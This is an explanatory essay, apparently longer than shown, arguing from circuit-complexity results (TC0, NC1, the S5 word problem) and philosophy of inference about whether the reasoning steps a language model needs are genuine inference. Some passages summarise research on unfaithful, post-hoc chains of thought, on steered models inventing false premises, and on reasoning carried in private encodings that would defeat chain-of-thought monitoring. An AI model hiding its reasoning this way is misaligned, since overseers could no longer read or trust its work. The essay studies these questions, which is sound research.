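# Are the written reasoning steps that a language model cannot do without genuine inference?

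## What is the argument that needed steps are genuine inference?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most current models write out intermediate steps before they answer a hard question, and the steps often read like a person's working. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether such a model is reasoning. A program built from a vast amount of human writing could plausibly produce sentences that look like reasoning without doing any. One argument that the model is reasoning starts from mathematical theory, which indicates that for some problems a model of the usual design cannot reach the answer unless it writes steps. If so, the steps help produce the answer, and a conclusion that depends on them looks like a good candidate for a real inference by a machine.

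### How a language model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nearly all current models use a network design called the transformer, which Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The model turns each input token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and sends the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes some information from other tokens into every token's vector, so the vector for "it" can reflect which noun "it" refers to. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Given "To be or not to", it will probably rank "be" highest. It then picks one token, usually with some randomness. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, which yields one new token.

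To write more than one token, the program adds each new token to the end of the text and runs the whole network again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$, where $S_k$ is the text after $k$ passes, $M$ is the network together with the choice of a token, and $\oplus$ means "add to the end". Each pass uses the same number of layers, however hard the question is, and only the text carries over to the next pass. Real systems do store some vectors to save time, but the network would compute exactly the same vectors again from the tokens.

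Levy and colleagues compare a language model writing out its reasoning to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. They would soon start writing down partial results, since they would forget anything they didn't write. They might also do several sums in their head before writing one number, or use abbreviations nobody else could follow.

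A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer and then reads back. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) showed models a few worked examples with the steps written out, and the models then wrote steps for new problems. They suggested that this might help partly because problems that take more steps get more computation. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought without such examples. Much of that training rewards only a correct final answer, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, so it doesn't directly train the steps to be true or even readable.

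### Work that can be shared out, and work that apparently cannot

A fixed number of layers matters, even though each layer does an enormous amount of arithmetic, because some work can be done in parallel and some has to be done serially. Adding up 1,024 numbers is work that can be done in parallel. One clerk needs 1,023 additions, one after another, but 512 clerks can each add a pair, then 256 of them can add the resulting pairs, and so on, until the total is ready after ten rounds.

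Another calculation starts with a number, squares it, divides by some fixed large number and keeps only the remainder. It then does the same to the remainder, and so on a million times. With 77 as the fixed number and 5 as the start, the sequence begins 5, 25, 9, 4. Extra clerks can speed up each squaring a little, but they can't begin the tenth squaring until the ninth is done. Anyone who knows the prime factors of the fixed number can take a shortcut. Nobody has found a shortcut that works without them, although nobody has proved that none exists.

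A transformer resembles a very large office of clerks who can work for only a limited number of rounds. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make the same distinction between width and depth for circuits in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. The depth of a circuit measures how long a computation must take even with one processor for every gate. By this measure, a single forward pass is shallow, though it is wide enough to do many calculations at once.

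### Inferring and merely causing

Philosophers use "infer" for something narrower than one thought causing another. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) gives the example of a person who believes that it rained last night, and that if it rained the streets are wet, and who concludes that the streets are wet. In someone else, the thought of last night's rain might trigger a memory of a childhood holiday. One thought causes another in both people, but only the first person bases a conclusion on premises, and only that step can sensibly be called good or bad. Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, describes inference as something that reflects well or badly on the person. As a practical test, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, treat a link between thoughts as mere association if reasons do not change it. For example, someone who was sick after eating lutefisk,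 a Nordic fish dish, may still feel ill at the smell after learning that poison caused the sickness. Philosophers disagree about what else inference requires. Boghossian holds that the person must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw it for that reason.

### The worry about answers fixed in advance

A pupil who has copied an answer from the back of the book can still hand in a page of working. The working may even be valid, but it is not how the pupil got the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) call the equivalent in a language model "post-hoc reasoning", meaning reasoning that the model produces after its conclusion is already guaranteed.

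In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five fairly small models four kinds of yes-or-no questions. They recorded each model's internal vectors at the last token before the chain of thought and tried to predict the final answer from them, scoring the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On questions about anachronisms and socially acceptable behavior, the score was above 0.98 for every model, so the vectors already contained some form of the answer before the first written step. When the researchers pushed the vectors toward the opposite answer, the models often switched to it and sometimes wrote false premises to support it, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

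Logical deduction differed, with scores from 0.69 to 0.88. Writing steps also helped most on this task, raising the larger Gemma 2 model from 65 to 90 percent correct. Cox and colleagues take this to suggest that the models work out these answers while writing. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the pattern holds between tasks but not between models. On logical deduction, the model that gained most from its steps was also the one whose answer was easiest to predict in advance.

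Still, the contrast shows that a defender of machine inference should look at cases where a single pass cannot produce the answer. In those cases no answer exists before the writing starts, so the steps cannot be a story made up to fit one. The open question is what kind of process produces the answers, not how good they are. Models had proved major theorems by late 2026. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis by Anthropic's models that November.

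### The argument in five premises

1. Some problems are beyond any transformer of fixed depth that must answer in one forward pass.
2. In a standard transformer, long serial work must go through written tokens.
3. So when a model reliably solves such problems, its tokens have carried intermediate results.
4. The tokens did this through their content, that is, through what the steps state.
5. Whatever reaches a conclusion from premises in this way infers it.

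It follows that a model which reliably solves such problems by writing steps makes inferences.

Premise 1 is mathematical, with two qualifications. First, theorists have proved upper limits on what a fixed stack of layers can compute, stated in terms of circuit classes. But the claim that particular problems lie beyond those limits generally rests on unproved conjectures that most specialists believe. Second, the limits concern problems of unbounded length, so a model may well manage three squarings in one pass.

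Premise 2 is a mathematical claim once the network's design is fixed. Korbak and colleagues explain that within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, and that it can return from the top layer to the bottom only as a token. The premise includes the word "standard" because it does not apply to a network that feeds its internal vectors back into itself.

Premise 3 needs the further empirical claim that the model solved the hard problem and not an easier one with the same answers. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found reasoning models solving visual puzzles through surface-level shortcuts, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). The same article reports that ordinary software often guides and checks a model's work. When it does, some of the serial computation may have happened outside the model.

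Premise 4 is also empirical, but it is harder to establish because a token can be necessary without meaning what it seems to mean. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. One program might write 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Another might add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten from every number it reads, and so write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Its intermediate numbers are just as necessary, but every one is wrong if read at face value. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports a different objection, that performance on some tasks improves even when the extra tokens are only dots. The dots are the weaker objection, because a row of dots holds no intermediate result and so cannot carry a long serial computation. The coded numbers do hold results, and someone could fairly reply that they have content,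 only in a private notation. Korbak and colleagues think such codes are unlikely in current models, because training on human text inclines models to use words roughly as people do, but they allow that further training could weaken this tendency.

Premise 5 is philosophical, and no experiment will settle it on its own. *“Reasoning” Models, Philosophy of Inference, and Artificial Epistemic Agency*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, notes that research on whether chains of thought are faithful has mostly looked at patterns of input and output, while philosophers ask whether a thinker draws a conclusion because of how she construes the evidence. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) rejects the premise's application to transformers, arguing that standard definitions of reasoning do not fit what they compute. Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that models, if they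 think at all, probably only associate, because the ways of changing a model's transitions look like conditioning rather than giving it reasons. Millière and Buckner find the case for machine reasoning tenuous on accounts that require personal endorsement, but increasingly suggestive on accounts that require only structured, rule-like transitions.

The argument in this form combines claims from several publications, none of which makes the whole case. Korbak and colleagues come closest on premises 1 to 3. They write that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps "must" pass through the chain of thought, but they are concerned with whether people can monitor AI systems for misbehavior, and they take no position on what inferring is. *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, contrasts immediate answers, which draw on similar human answers in the training text, with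 answers given after written steps, which those steps are more likely to determine. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds chains of thought at least analogous to human thinking out loud, where spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, go further and count the imitation of thinking out loud as a form of reasoning. They cite the theorem that written steps enlarge the class of solvable problems, but they rest their case mainly on what the imitation achieves, so someone could accept it even if every problem were solvable in one pass.

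### Needed in principle, needed in practice, in fact used

The claim that a model needed its steps can mean two things. Steps are needed in principle if no transformer of fixed depth could solve the problem at every length without intermediate tokens. Only a proof can establish this, because the claim covers all such networks, including ones nobody has built. Steps are needed in practice if a given trained model fails at the task without writing them. An experimenter can check this by forbidding the steps, but the result may not hold for other models. For example, a particular model may fail at long multiplication unless it writes out steps. The known limits do not rule out a transformer that multiplies in one pass, because circuits of constant depth can multiply two numbers of any length.

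A model can use a step it does not need, in the sense that its answer would have been different if the step had been. On the anachronism questions, Cox and colleagues found that writing steps added little accuracy on average. But when they substituted a chain containing a mistake that pointed to the wrong answer, every model switched more than half of the answers they tested. A chain may also be necessary as a whole but contain many sentences that do not affect the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models typically settle on an answer well before they stop writing, and that cutting the remainder shortened chains of thought by up to 55 percent with negligible loss.

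A reasoning step is load-bearing if the model needs it, in principle or in practice, and the answer actually depends on it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) uses the term for dependence alone, and reports that dependence grows as tasks get harder for the model. This gives the argument some support, since it requires the steps a model needs to be the steps its answer depends on.

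Premise 1 requires that the steps be needed in principle. Where no theorem shows this, a defender can argue instead that they are needed in practice, since the model fails when it isn't allowed to write them. This standard covers many more tasks, including most of the arithmetic and the chained factual questions that experimenters have given models. But it also weakens the link to premise 3. A model may fail without steps only because it was never trained to answer immediately, or because it lacked the extra computation that additional tokens of any kind would have allowed.

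## What can a transformer not compute in a single pass?

The argument's first premise is that some problems are beyond any transformer of fixed depth that answers in one forward pass. Theorists who work on this premise treat the pass as a circuit because, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a transformer computes in a fixed number of parallel stages. This makes it more like a circuit than a machine that moves from one state to the next. Results about circuits then carry over to transformers.

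### Circuits and five classes of problem

A circuit is a network of gates without loops. Its inputs are bits, each 0 or 1, and every gate computes one bit from the bits that feed into it. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.

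Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits, one for each length $n$, and ask how size and depth grow with $n$. A family has polynomial size if the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^5$.

| Class | What it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates | Adding two binary numbers |
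| TC0 | The same, with majority gates as well | Parity: is the number of 1s odd? |
| NC1 | Polynomial size, gates with at most two inputs, and depth that grows with the logarithm of $n$ | Working out a true-or-false formula with brackets |
| L | An ordinary computer whose working memory grows with the logarithm of $n$ | Following arrows from square to square on a board |
| P | An ordinary computer that takes a polynomial number of steps | Working out the output of a given circuit |

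A circuit can find all the carries in a binary addition at once, although schoolchildren add from right to left and carry as they go. A carry reaches a given column exactly when some column to its right has two 1s and every column in between has at least one 1. The circuit can check every such possibility at the same time, in a few layers of AND and OR gates.

A circuit of majority gates can compute parity by counting the inputs that are 1. A majority gate padded with constant inputs can test whether at least $k$ of the real inputs are 1, for any $k$. With a thousand inputs, the circuit runs a thousand such tests in parallel. If the test for $k = 7$ passes and the test for $k = 8$ fails, the count is seven, which is odd.

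In the arrow problem, each square points to another, and the task is to tell whether following the arrows from the first square leads to the last. The computer needs to store only its current square and the number of moves it has made, which take about ten bits each on a board of 1,024 squares.

Each class in the table contains all the classes above it. Theorists have proved that TC0 is larger than AC0. They have not proved that NC1, L or P contains anything that TC0 lacks, although nearly all of them believe it.

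### Why one pass stays inside TC0

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that TC0 circuits can compute anything that a transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision can compute in one pass. Logarithmic precision means that the network stores each number in a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the input in tokens. This is fairly generous. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of how much text a real model can take in, and 18 bits are enough to number each of those tokens separately.

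1. Suppose that the input has 1,024 tokens and that each number has 20 bits, which is twice the logarithm of 1,024.
2. A function of one such number has $2^{20}$ possible inputs, about a million, or $n^2$. A circuit can store the function as a lookup table, with an AND gate to recognize each row and an OR gate to collect the rows whose output is 1. The table has polynomial size and constant depth. Similar tables handle products, and the exponentials that attention uses to weigh tokens.
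3. Attention also adds up contributions from as many as $n$ tokens. A table for all of them together would be far too large, but majority gates can add $n$ numbers in constant depth, because they can count.
4. The circuit handles all token positions side by side, so each layer of the transformer costs a fixed depth. A fixed number of layers then costs a fixed total depth.

A longer text therefore makes the circuit wider but no deeper. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that larger vectors do not help either, since the TC0 limit holds even if the vectors grow polynomially with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that parallelism explains both the limit and the success of transformers. Developers can train transformers on vast amounts of text because they do so much in parallel, but any equally parallel design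 will probably have similar limits.

Actual models use 16 or 32 bits per number, however long the text is. Li and colleagues proved that this constant precision lowers the limit from TC0 to AC0. Rounding explains the drop, because it makes running totals unreliable and the network needs reliable totals to do what majority gates do. In the standard 16-bit format, 2,048 plus 1 rounds back to 2,048, so a running total of 1s stays there. Adding the same number to two totals and rounding also never reverses their order. Repeated identical additions can therefore push a total up or down until it stops changing, but they can't make it alternate between two values, as a tally of odd and even would have to.

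### Shuffling five objects

The best-known problem that probably lies outside TC0 is the word problem for S5, the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given a list of rearrangements, the task is to find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying them all in order. For example, the objects could be five cups in a row, and the list could be "swap the first two, then move the last to the front."

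In the 1980s David Barrington proved that this problem is complete for NC1, meaning that it lies in NC1 and a very simple circuit can translate every other problem in NC1 into it. The translation represents "false" as a list that leaves every cup in place and "true" as a list that moves all five cups around a single cycle. Two such lists, A and B, can be combined by performing A, then B, then undoing A, then undoing B. If A does nothing, B and its reversal cancel out, and if B does nothing, A and its reversal cancel out. So if either list stands for "false", the combined list leaves every cup in place and also stands for "false".

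If both are true, the outcome depends on the cycles. Suppose A sends position 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1, while B sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. The four moves together send 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1. This is again a single cycle through all five positions, so the combined list stands for "A and B". Relabeling the positions turns this cycle into whichever one the next stage needs. Adding the reverse of the "true" cycle to the end of a list gives NOT, since a true list then does nothing and a false one becomes a cycle. AND and NOT are enough to build any circuit.

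Each AND makes the list about four times as long. A circuit of depth $\log_2 n$ therefore becomes a list of about $4^{\log_2 n} = n^2$ shuffles, which is still polynomial. Five is the smallest number of cups for which this works. With four, repeated combinations of this kind eventually leave every cup where it started, and the four-cup word problem is in TC0.

### Evaluating a circuit

The circuit value problem is harder still, as far as anyone knows. The task is to compute a circuit's output, given a description of the circuit and its input bits. An ordinary computer can do this by evaluating the gates in order. The problem is complete for P, because one can lay out any polynomial-time computation as a circuit, with a row of gates for the state of the computer after each step. A program that takes $T$ steps can be converted into a circuit with about $T \log T$ gates.

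Formulas belong in NC1 because they use each intermediate result only once. Gates in a circuit can reuse earlier results freely, and nobody knows a general way to evaluate such a circuit without computing those results first.

### What depends on unproved conjectures

If TC0 and NC1 are different, no transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision solves the word problem for S5 at every length. Such a transformer would put the problem in TC0, and by Barrington's translation every other problem in NC1 would be in TC0 too. Similarly, if TC0 and P are different, no such transformer solves the circuit value problem at every length. The conjecture that TC0 differs from P is the safer one, because NC1 lies inside P and so a proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would prove both.

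If either conjecture is false, the proof that transformers cannot solve the corresponding problem no longer holds. They may still be unable to solve it, because TC0 is only an upper limit on what they can compute.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have proved that TC0 is separate from NC1 or from P, despite rapid progress on other open problems in the field. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Its author, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, wrote that none of them brought a solution to P versus NP any closer. His index of the theoretical results, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), includes work on depth-three circuits and a proof that parity lies outside a quantum counterpart of AC0, but no paper listed there appears, from its title, to separate TC0 from NC1 or P.

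The most similar result came on November 23, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Algebraic circuits build polynomials by adding and multiplying, and VP ≠ VNP means that no such circuits of polynomial size compute the permanent, a sum of products taken from a square table of numbers. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result does not imply the corresponding separation for ordinary AND-OR-NOT circuits, because algebraic circuits could be much weaker. The result also provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would leave the transformer question open, since TC0 could in principle equal P while P differed from NP.

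OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 is likewise about arithmetic circuits, as Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) notes. But one step in the proof may also apply to ordinary circuits. OpenAI proved that tensor networks, a related kind of network, must grow faster than their input to check whether all the items in a list are different. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) translates this into a conditional bound for ordinary Boolean circuits. Even without the condition, the bound would not put anything outside TC0, because a constant-depth circuit can check a list for repeats by comparing every pair of items at once.

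#### Why the separation is hard to prove

The best known general lower bounds for constant-depth majority circuits are very weak. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalog of open problems checked in August 2026, explains that computing parity at depth $d$ takes at least about $n^{1+c^{-d}}$ wires, where a wire is a connection between gates and $c$ is about 2.41. At depth 5 with a million inputs, ignoring constant factors, this is about 1.2 million wires, barely more than one per input. Yet Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved in 2019 that a bound of this form for an NC1-complete problem would show that TC0 ≠ NC1 if it held for every $c$ above 1. The known bound falls short only in its constant, so the gap looks small on paper, but nobody had improved that constant since 1997.

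A more general obstacle is the natural-proofs barrier. Many lower-bound proofs identify an easily checked property that most functions have but the functions computable in some class lack. If the class contains pseudorandom functions, which are efficient to compute but look random, checking for that property would distinguish them from truly random functions, so they would not be pseudorandom after all. Cryptographers have candidates for such functions in TC0, so a proof that TC0 is limited probably needs another approach. The VP ≠ VNP proofs may use one. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, points out that they end with diagonalization, an old technique that should avoid the barrier because it builds a problem that differs from everything in a class.

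#### Whether a failed conjecture changed the picture

The limits on transformers never relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of finding values that make a certain kind of logical formula true, needs time exponential in the number of variables. Theorists had based many other hardness results on it.

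The refutation could still have helped prove a lower bound for TC0, because Ryan Williams had shown that a fast enough satisfiability algorithm for a class of circuits yields a proof that some very hard problem lies outside the class. But the new algorithm works on formulas whose clauses each contain a fixed number of variables. Translating a general circuit into such a formula normally adds a variable for every gate, which cancels the speedup unless the circuit has barely more gates than inputs. TC0 circuits can have any polynomial number of gates. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow describes a similar problem with extending the algorithm to other search problems and mentions no new circuit lower bounds. Nobody appears to have announced one for TC0 since.

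The episode weakens one reason for trusting TC0 ≠ NC1, that able people have looked for a clever parallel method and found none, because able people had also looked for faster 3-SAT algorithms. Still, the experts' views did not change much. Aaronson lowered his estimate of the probability that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent after the refutation, then raised it to 96 after the proof that VP ≠ VNP.

### Limits that need no conjecture

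Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in the early 1980s that parity lies outside AC0, as did Miklós Ajtai independently. One way to prove it is to fix most of the inputs at random. A single 0 determines the output of an AND gate and a single 1 determines that of an OR gate, so wide gates are almost certain to become constant. After a few rounds of this, the output of a constant-depth circuit hardly depends on the remaining inputs, while parity still depends on all of them.

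Together with the AC0 limit, this gives an unconditional version of premise 1. No transformer of fixed depth and constant precision can compute parity or solve the word problem for S5 at every length, because both problems lie outside AC0. The parity result supports the argument less than it seems to, because parity is easy to compute in parallel, as the majority circuit shows. The network fails because rounding makes its totals inexact, not because the work is serial. Li and colleagues also report that a single layer is enough for parity in practice. A number in the standard 32-bit format can count 1s exactly up to 16,777,216, so rounding need not interfere at ordinary lengths.

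A transformer with logarithmic precision also provably cannot solve some problems in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that one simple algorithm generates its TC0 circuits for all input lengths, and such circuits can solve only problems in L. A theorem from 1965 shows that computers with polynomial memory can solve more problems than those with logarithmic memory. So no fixed transformer of this kind can decide in one pass who would win from every position of the board game Hex, on boards of every size. Writing a polynomial number of steps would probably not help, because the model would still be limited to problems in P, and few theorists believe that P contains this one. The argument therefore depends on problems outside TC0 but inside P, and the proofs about those problems rely on conjectures.

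The Hex result also assumes that one network handles inputs of every length. In *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow suggests that trained networks are better seen as nonuniform circuits, which need not follow a common procedure across sizes, because developers retrain larger networks with new weights. Theorists have not been able to prove even that nonuniform TC0 circuits cannot solve every problem in NEXP, a very large class of problems whose solutions can take exponential time to check.

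*Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer*, by Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu (2024), proves an unconditional limit on decoders, the type of transformer used in current language models. The proof relies on the fact that each token in a decoder can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens, a restriction that general circuits lack. The task is sequential function composition. The input gives a starting value and several functions, which act as lookup tables. The model must look up the value in the first table, look up the result in the second, and so on. For any fixed number of layers $L$, a decoder composing $L$ functions needs vectors whose length grows as a power of the input length $n$. One more layer makes the task exponentially easier, and so does writing intermediate steps.

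Their proof treats the decoder as a group of players who each hold part of the input and can receive messages only from players before them. If the messages are short, the players cannot distinguish some inputs that have different answers. The proof relies heavily on messages traveling in only one direction. An encoder, whose tokens can also attend to later tokens, needs far fewer layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that a similar bound for encoders would imply new lower bounds for constant-depth circuits, which current techniques cannot prove.

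This result is good evidence, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that a single pass can lack the depth for a task that written steps make easy. But it does not show that the task is inherently serial, because a machine in which information flows differently could do much of it in parallel. The power of $n$ in the bound also shrinks very quickly as layers are added, so the bound rules out nothing at realistic lengths for a model with dozens of layers.

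### What the theorems imply for a model of real size

The conditional results have the same limitation. They show that a fixed network must fail at some length, but not at which length. The grouping of shuffles does not affect the result, so a network can combine a list of 1,024 shuffles in neighboring pairs, as the clerks did with their 1,024 numbers, and finish in ten rounds. A list of 262,144 shuffles, which would fill the longest inputs that many models accept, needs 18 rounds.

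The ten rounds needed for 1,024 shuffles might fit within the dozens of layers of a real model, though each round could take more than one layer. A model that writes out its progress through the shuffles may therefore not have needed to do so. In the comments on Fortnow's 2025 post, a reader asked why theorists assume constant depth when each new model has more layers. The reply was that asymptotics are admittedly hard to match with real systems, and that even a "shallow" network may have hundreds of layers.

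Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer can solve the word problem for S5 at every length, and decide whether two points in a network of lines are connected, if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. They also trained transformers on problems that require keeping track of a changing state, and the depth the models needed was close to what the theory predicts. A given language model still may not have learned to use its layers this way, because the theorem shows that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

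Extra width is a poor substitute for depth. A table for combining two shuffles has 120 × 120 = 14,400 rows. Combining four at a time would cut the ten rounds to five, but the table would need about 207 million rows. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a network of fixed depth would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the list, whatever method it used.

Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, gives an extreme example of a theorem about all input lengths that makes no difference to any input that could arise. The algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could hold an input that large, so the algorithm speeds up no calculation that anyone could run. Likewise, the first failure that a limit on transformers makes unavoidable could come at a length that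 no model will ever read.

The theorems also concern the worst case, so a network might fail on only a few inputs of a given length. For shuffles, the failures would have to be more common. Any list can be randomized by inserting a random shuffle after each instruction and its reversal just before the next. The insertions cancel, except for the last, which is easy to undo at the end. Combining each instruction with the insertions next to it makes every item in the new list completely random. A network that was right about most random lists could therefore be used to solve any particular list, by randomizing it many times and taking the most common answer. Randomizing needs only constant depth, so if short, constant-depth computations cannot solve every list, they also fail on a substantial share of random ones. Nobody knows a similar method for circuits, and always answering 0 would be right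 for most circuits built mainly from AND gates.

The circuit value problem is in another respect the better example for the argument, because it has no known equivalent of combining shuffles in pairs. Suppose a circuit is 1,000 gates deep and a model has 100 layers. Each layer would have to cover ten levels of the circuit. With two-input gates, a bit can depend on as many as 1,024 bits from ten levels earlier, and a lookup table for all their combinations would have $2^{1024}$ rows. Covering three levels at a time would be manageable, since eight bits have only 256 combinations, but 100 layers would then cover only 300 levels. Letting the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input length would not be enough either, if theorists are right that P contains problems that no circuit of polynomial size and logarithmic depth can solve. A model of realistic size is therefore most likely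 to have too few layers when a problem involves a long chain of dependent results with no known way to combine them in advance.

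## How do written steps let a model compute more?

A model that writes before it answers runs an additional forward pass for each token it writes. The added computation helps, but the larger gain comes from running the passes in sequence, because each one can build on an earlier pass's result.

### The way back to the first layer

Within a pass, information moves only up the layers, even when it moves between tokens. At layer 5, a token's vector can take in other vectors only as they stood after layer 4. Suppose a model has 32 layers and completes a partial result at the third token by layer 30. The twelfth token can use that result at layer 31 and combine it with something else at layer 32, but it can't use it at layer 1. Adding more tokens to the input doesn't allow a longer chain of dependent operations, because the number of layers limits the chain's length.

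Writing out steps removes this limit, because each new token's vector enters the next pass at the first layer. All 32 layers can then use whatever the token records. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. If the model writes 1,000 tokens and then an answer, a chain of dependent operations can run through 1,001 passes, or 32,032 layers.

Each written token passes little information back to the model. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most $\log_2 128{,}000$ bits, or about 17, whereas a vector of 512 16-bit numbers, the size Li and colleagues used in their experiments, holds 8,192 bits. Ordinary text carries fewer than 17 bits per token because many tokens are predictable. If the program picks tokens partly at random, some of those bits are also noise, so theorists usually assume that it always picks the most probable token.

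A token's 17 bits are enough for many calculations. In the repeated squaring with 77, every remainder fits in seven bits. But with a 2,048-bit number in place of 77, as in real cryptography, each remainder would take at least 121 tokens. A token doesn't have to carry everything that later passes need, because the model can reread the question and the earlier text on each pass.

### One token for each gate

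Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with constant depth and precision can simulate any circuit of polynomial size $T$ by writing about $T$ tokens.

1. Number the inputs and gates so that every gate comes after the ones that feed into it.
2. Store the circuit in the position encodings, which are vectors that mark each token's place in the text. The encoding for each place contains the type of the next gate and the numbers of its inputs.
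3. In each pass, use attention to fetch the values of those inputs. They are already in the text, either as part of the question or as tokens that the model wrote earlier.
4. Compute the gate's value in the feed-forward network, the part of a layer that transforms each vector separately, and write it as the next token.

The paper's example is a circuit with two inputs and two gates. Gate 3 is the NOT of input 1, and gate 4 is the AND of input 2 and gate 3. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the model first fetches the 0, flips it and writes 1. In the next pass it fetches input 2 and the token it has just written. Both are 1, so it writes 1 as the answer.

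By writing out steps, a model can evaluate a circuit 1,000 levels deep, which would probably be too much for a single pass. Each pass computes only one gate, so the chain needs as many steps as the circuit has gates. The vectors need only enough room to number the gates, so their length grows with the logarithm of $n$. Wider vectors let the model do more per token. Li and colleagues showed that if the vectors' length may grow polynomially in $n$ and the precision logarithmically, each written token can record the output of an entire TC0 circuit.

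The written tokens in this network carry intermediate results by stating the values of particular gates, so premises 3 and 4 of the argument hold for it by design. But the designers put the circuit into the network, and they may use a different network for every input length. A trained model has one set of weights for all lengths, and nobody has chosen what its tokens should mean.

### Five cups and six instructions

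Suppose five cups, labeled A to E, stand in a row, as in the shuffling problem from the previous section. If a model writes down their order after each instruction, one network is enough to solve the problem for any number of instructions.

| Line | Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | A B C D E |
| 1 | Swap the first two | B A C D E |
| 2 | Move the last to the front | E B A C D |
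| 3 | Reverse the last three | E B D C A |
| 4 | Move the first to the end | B D C A E |
| 5 | Swap the first and third | C D B A E |
| 6 | Reverse the whole row | E A B D C |

To write line 4, the model needs only line 3 and the fourth instruction, so erasing lines 0 to 2 would not affect the rest. With 120 possible orders, a line contains just under seven bits, so a single token could hold it if the vocabulary had a symbol for each order. A mistake carries forward. If line 3 read E B C D A and the model followed the remaining instructions correctly, it would end with E A B C D.

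Six instructions are few enough for a single pass, because combining them in pairs takes only three rounds. The number of rounds grows with the length of the list, but the work for each written line stays the same.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that this method works for every task with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each pair of state and input symbol. In the cup task, the states are the 120 possible orders of the cups. The transformer writes one token for each new state and one more for the answer. In each pass, the latest token supplies the current state, attention fetches the next input symbol, and the feed-forward network looks up the result.

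Fetching the right symbol is harder than it sounds. The network has to match the number of lines it has written with a place in the list of instructions, and attention computes averages, not sums. A count of $x$ therefore arrives as $x/i$, where $i$ is the number of tokens so far. A count of 3 is 0.3 at the tenth token and 0.15 at the twentieth. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales a vector to a fixed length. They put $x/i$ and $1/i$ in one vector, together with their negatives, and normalize it. The factor $1/i$ then cancels, so that

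$$\phi(x/i,\, 1/i) = \phi(x,\, 1),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the normalized vector. Two of these vectors match perfectly exactly when the two counts are equal, which is the kind of comparison that attention makes.

### From states to a whole computer

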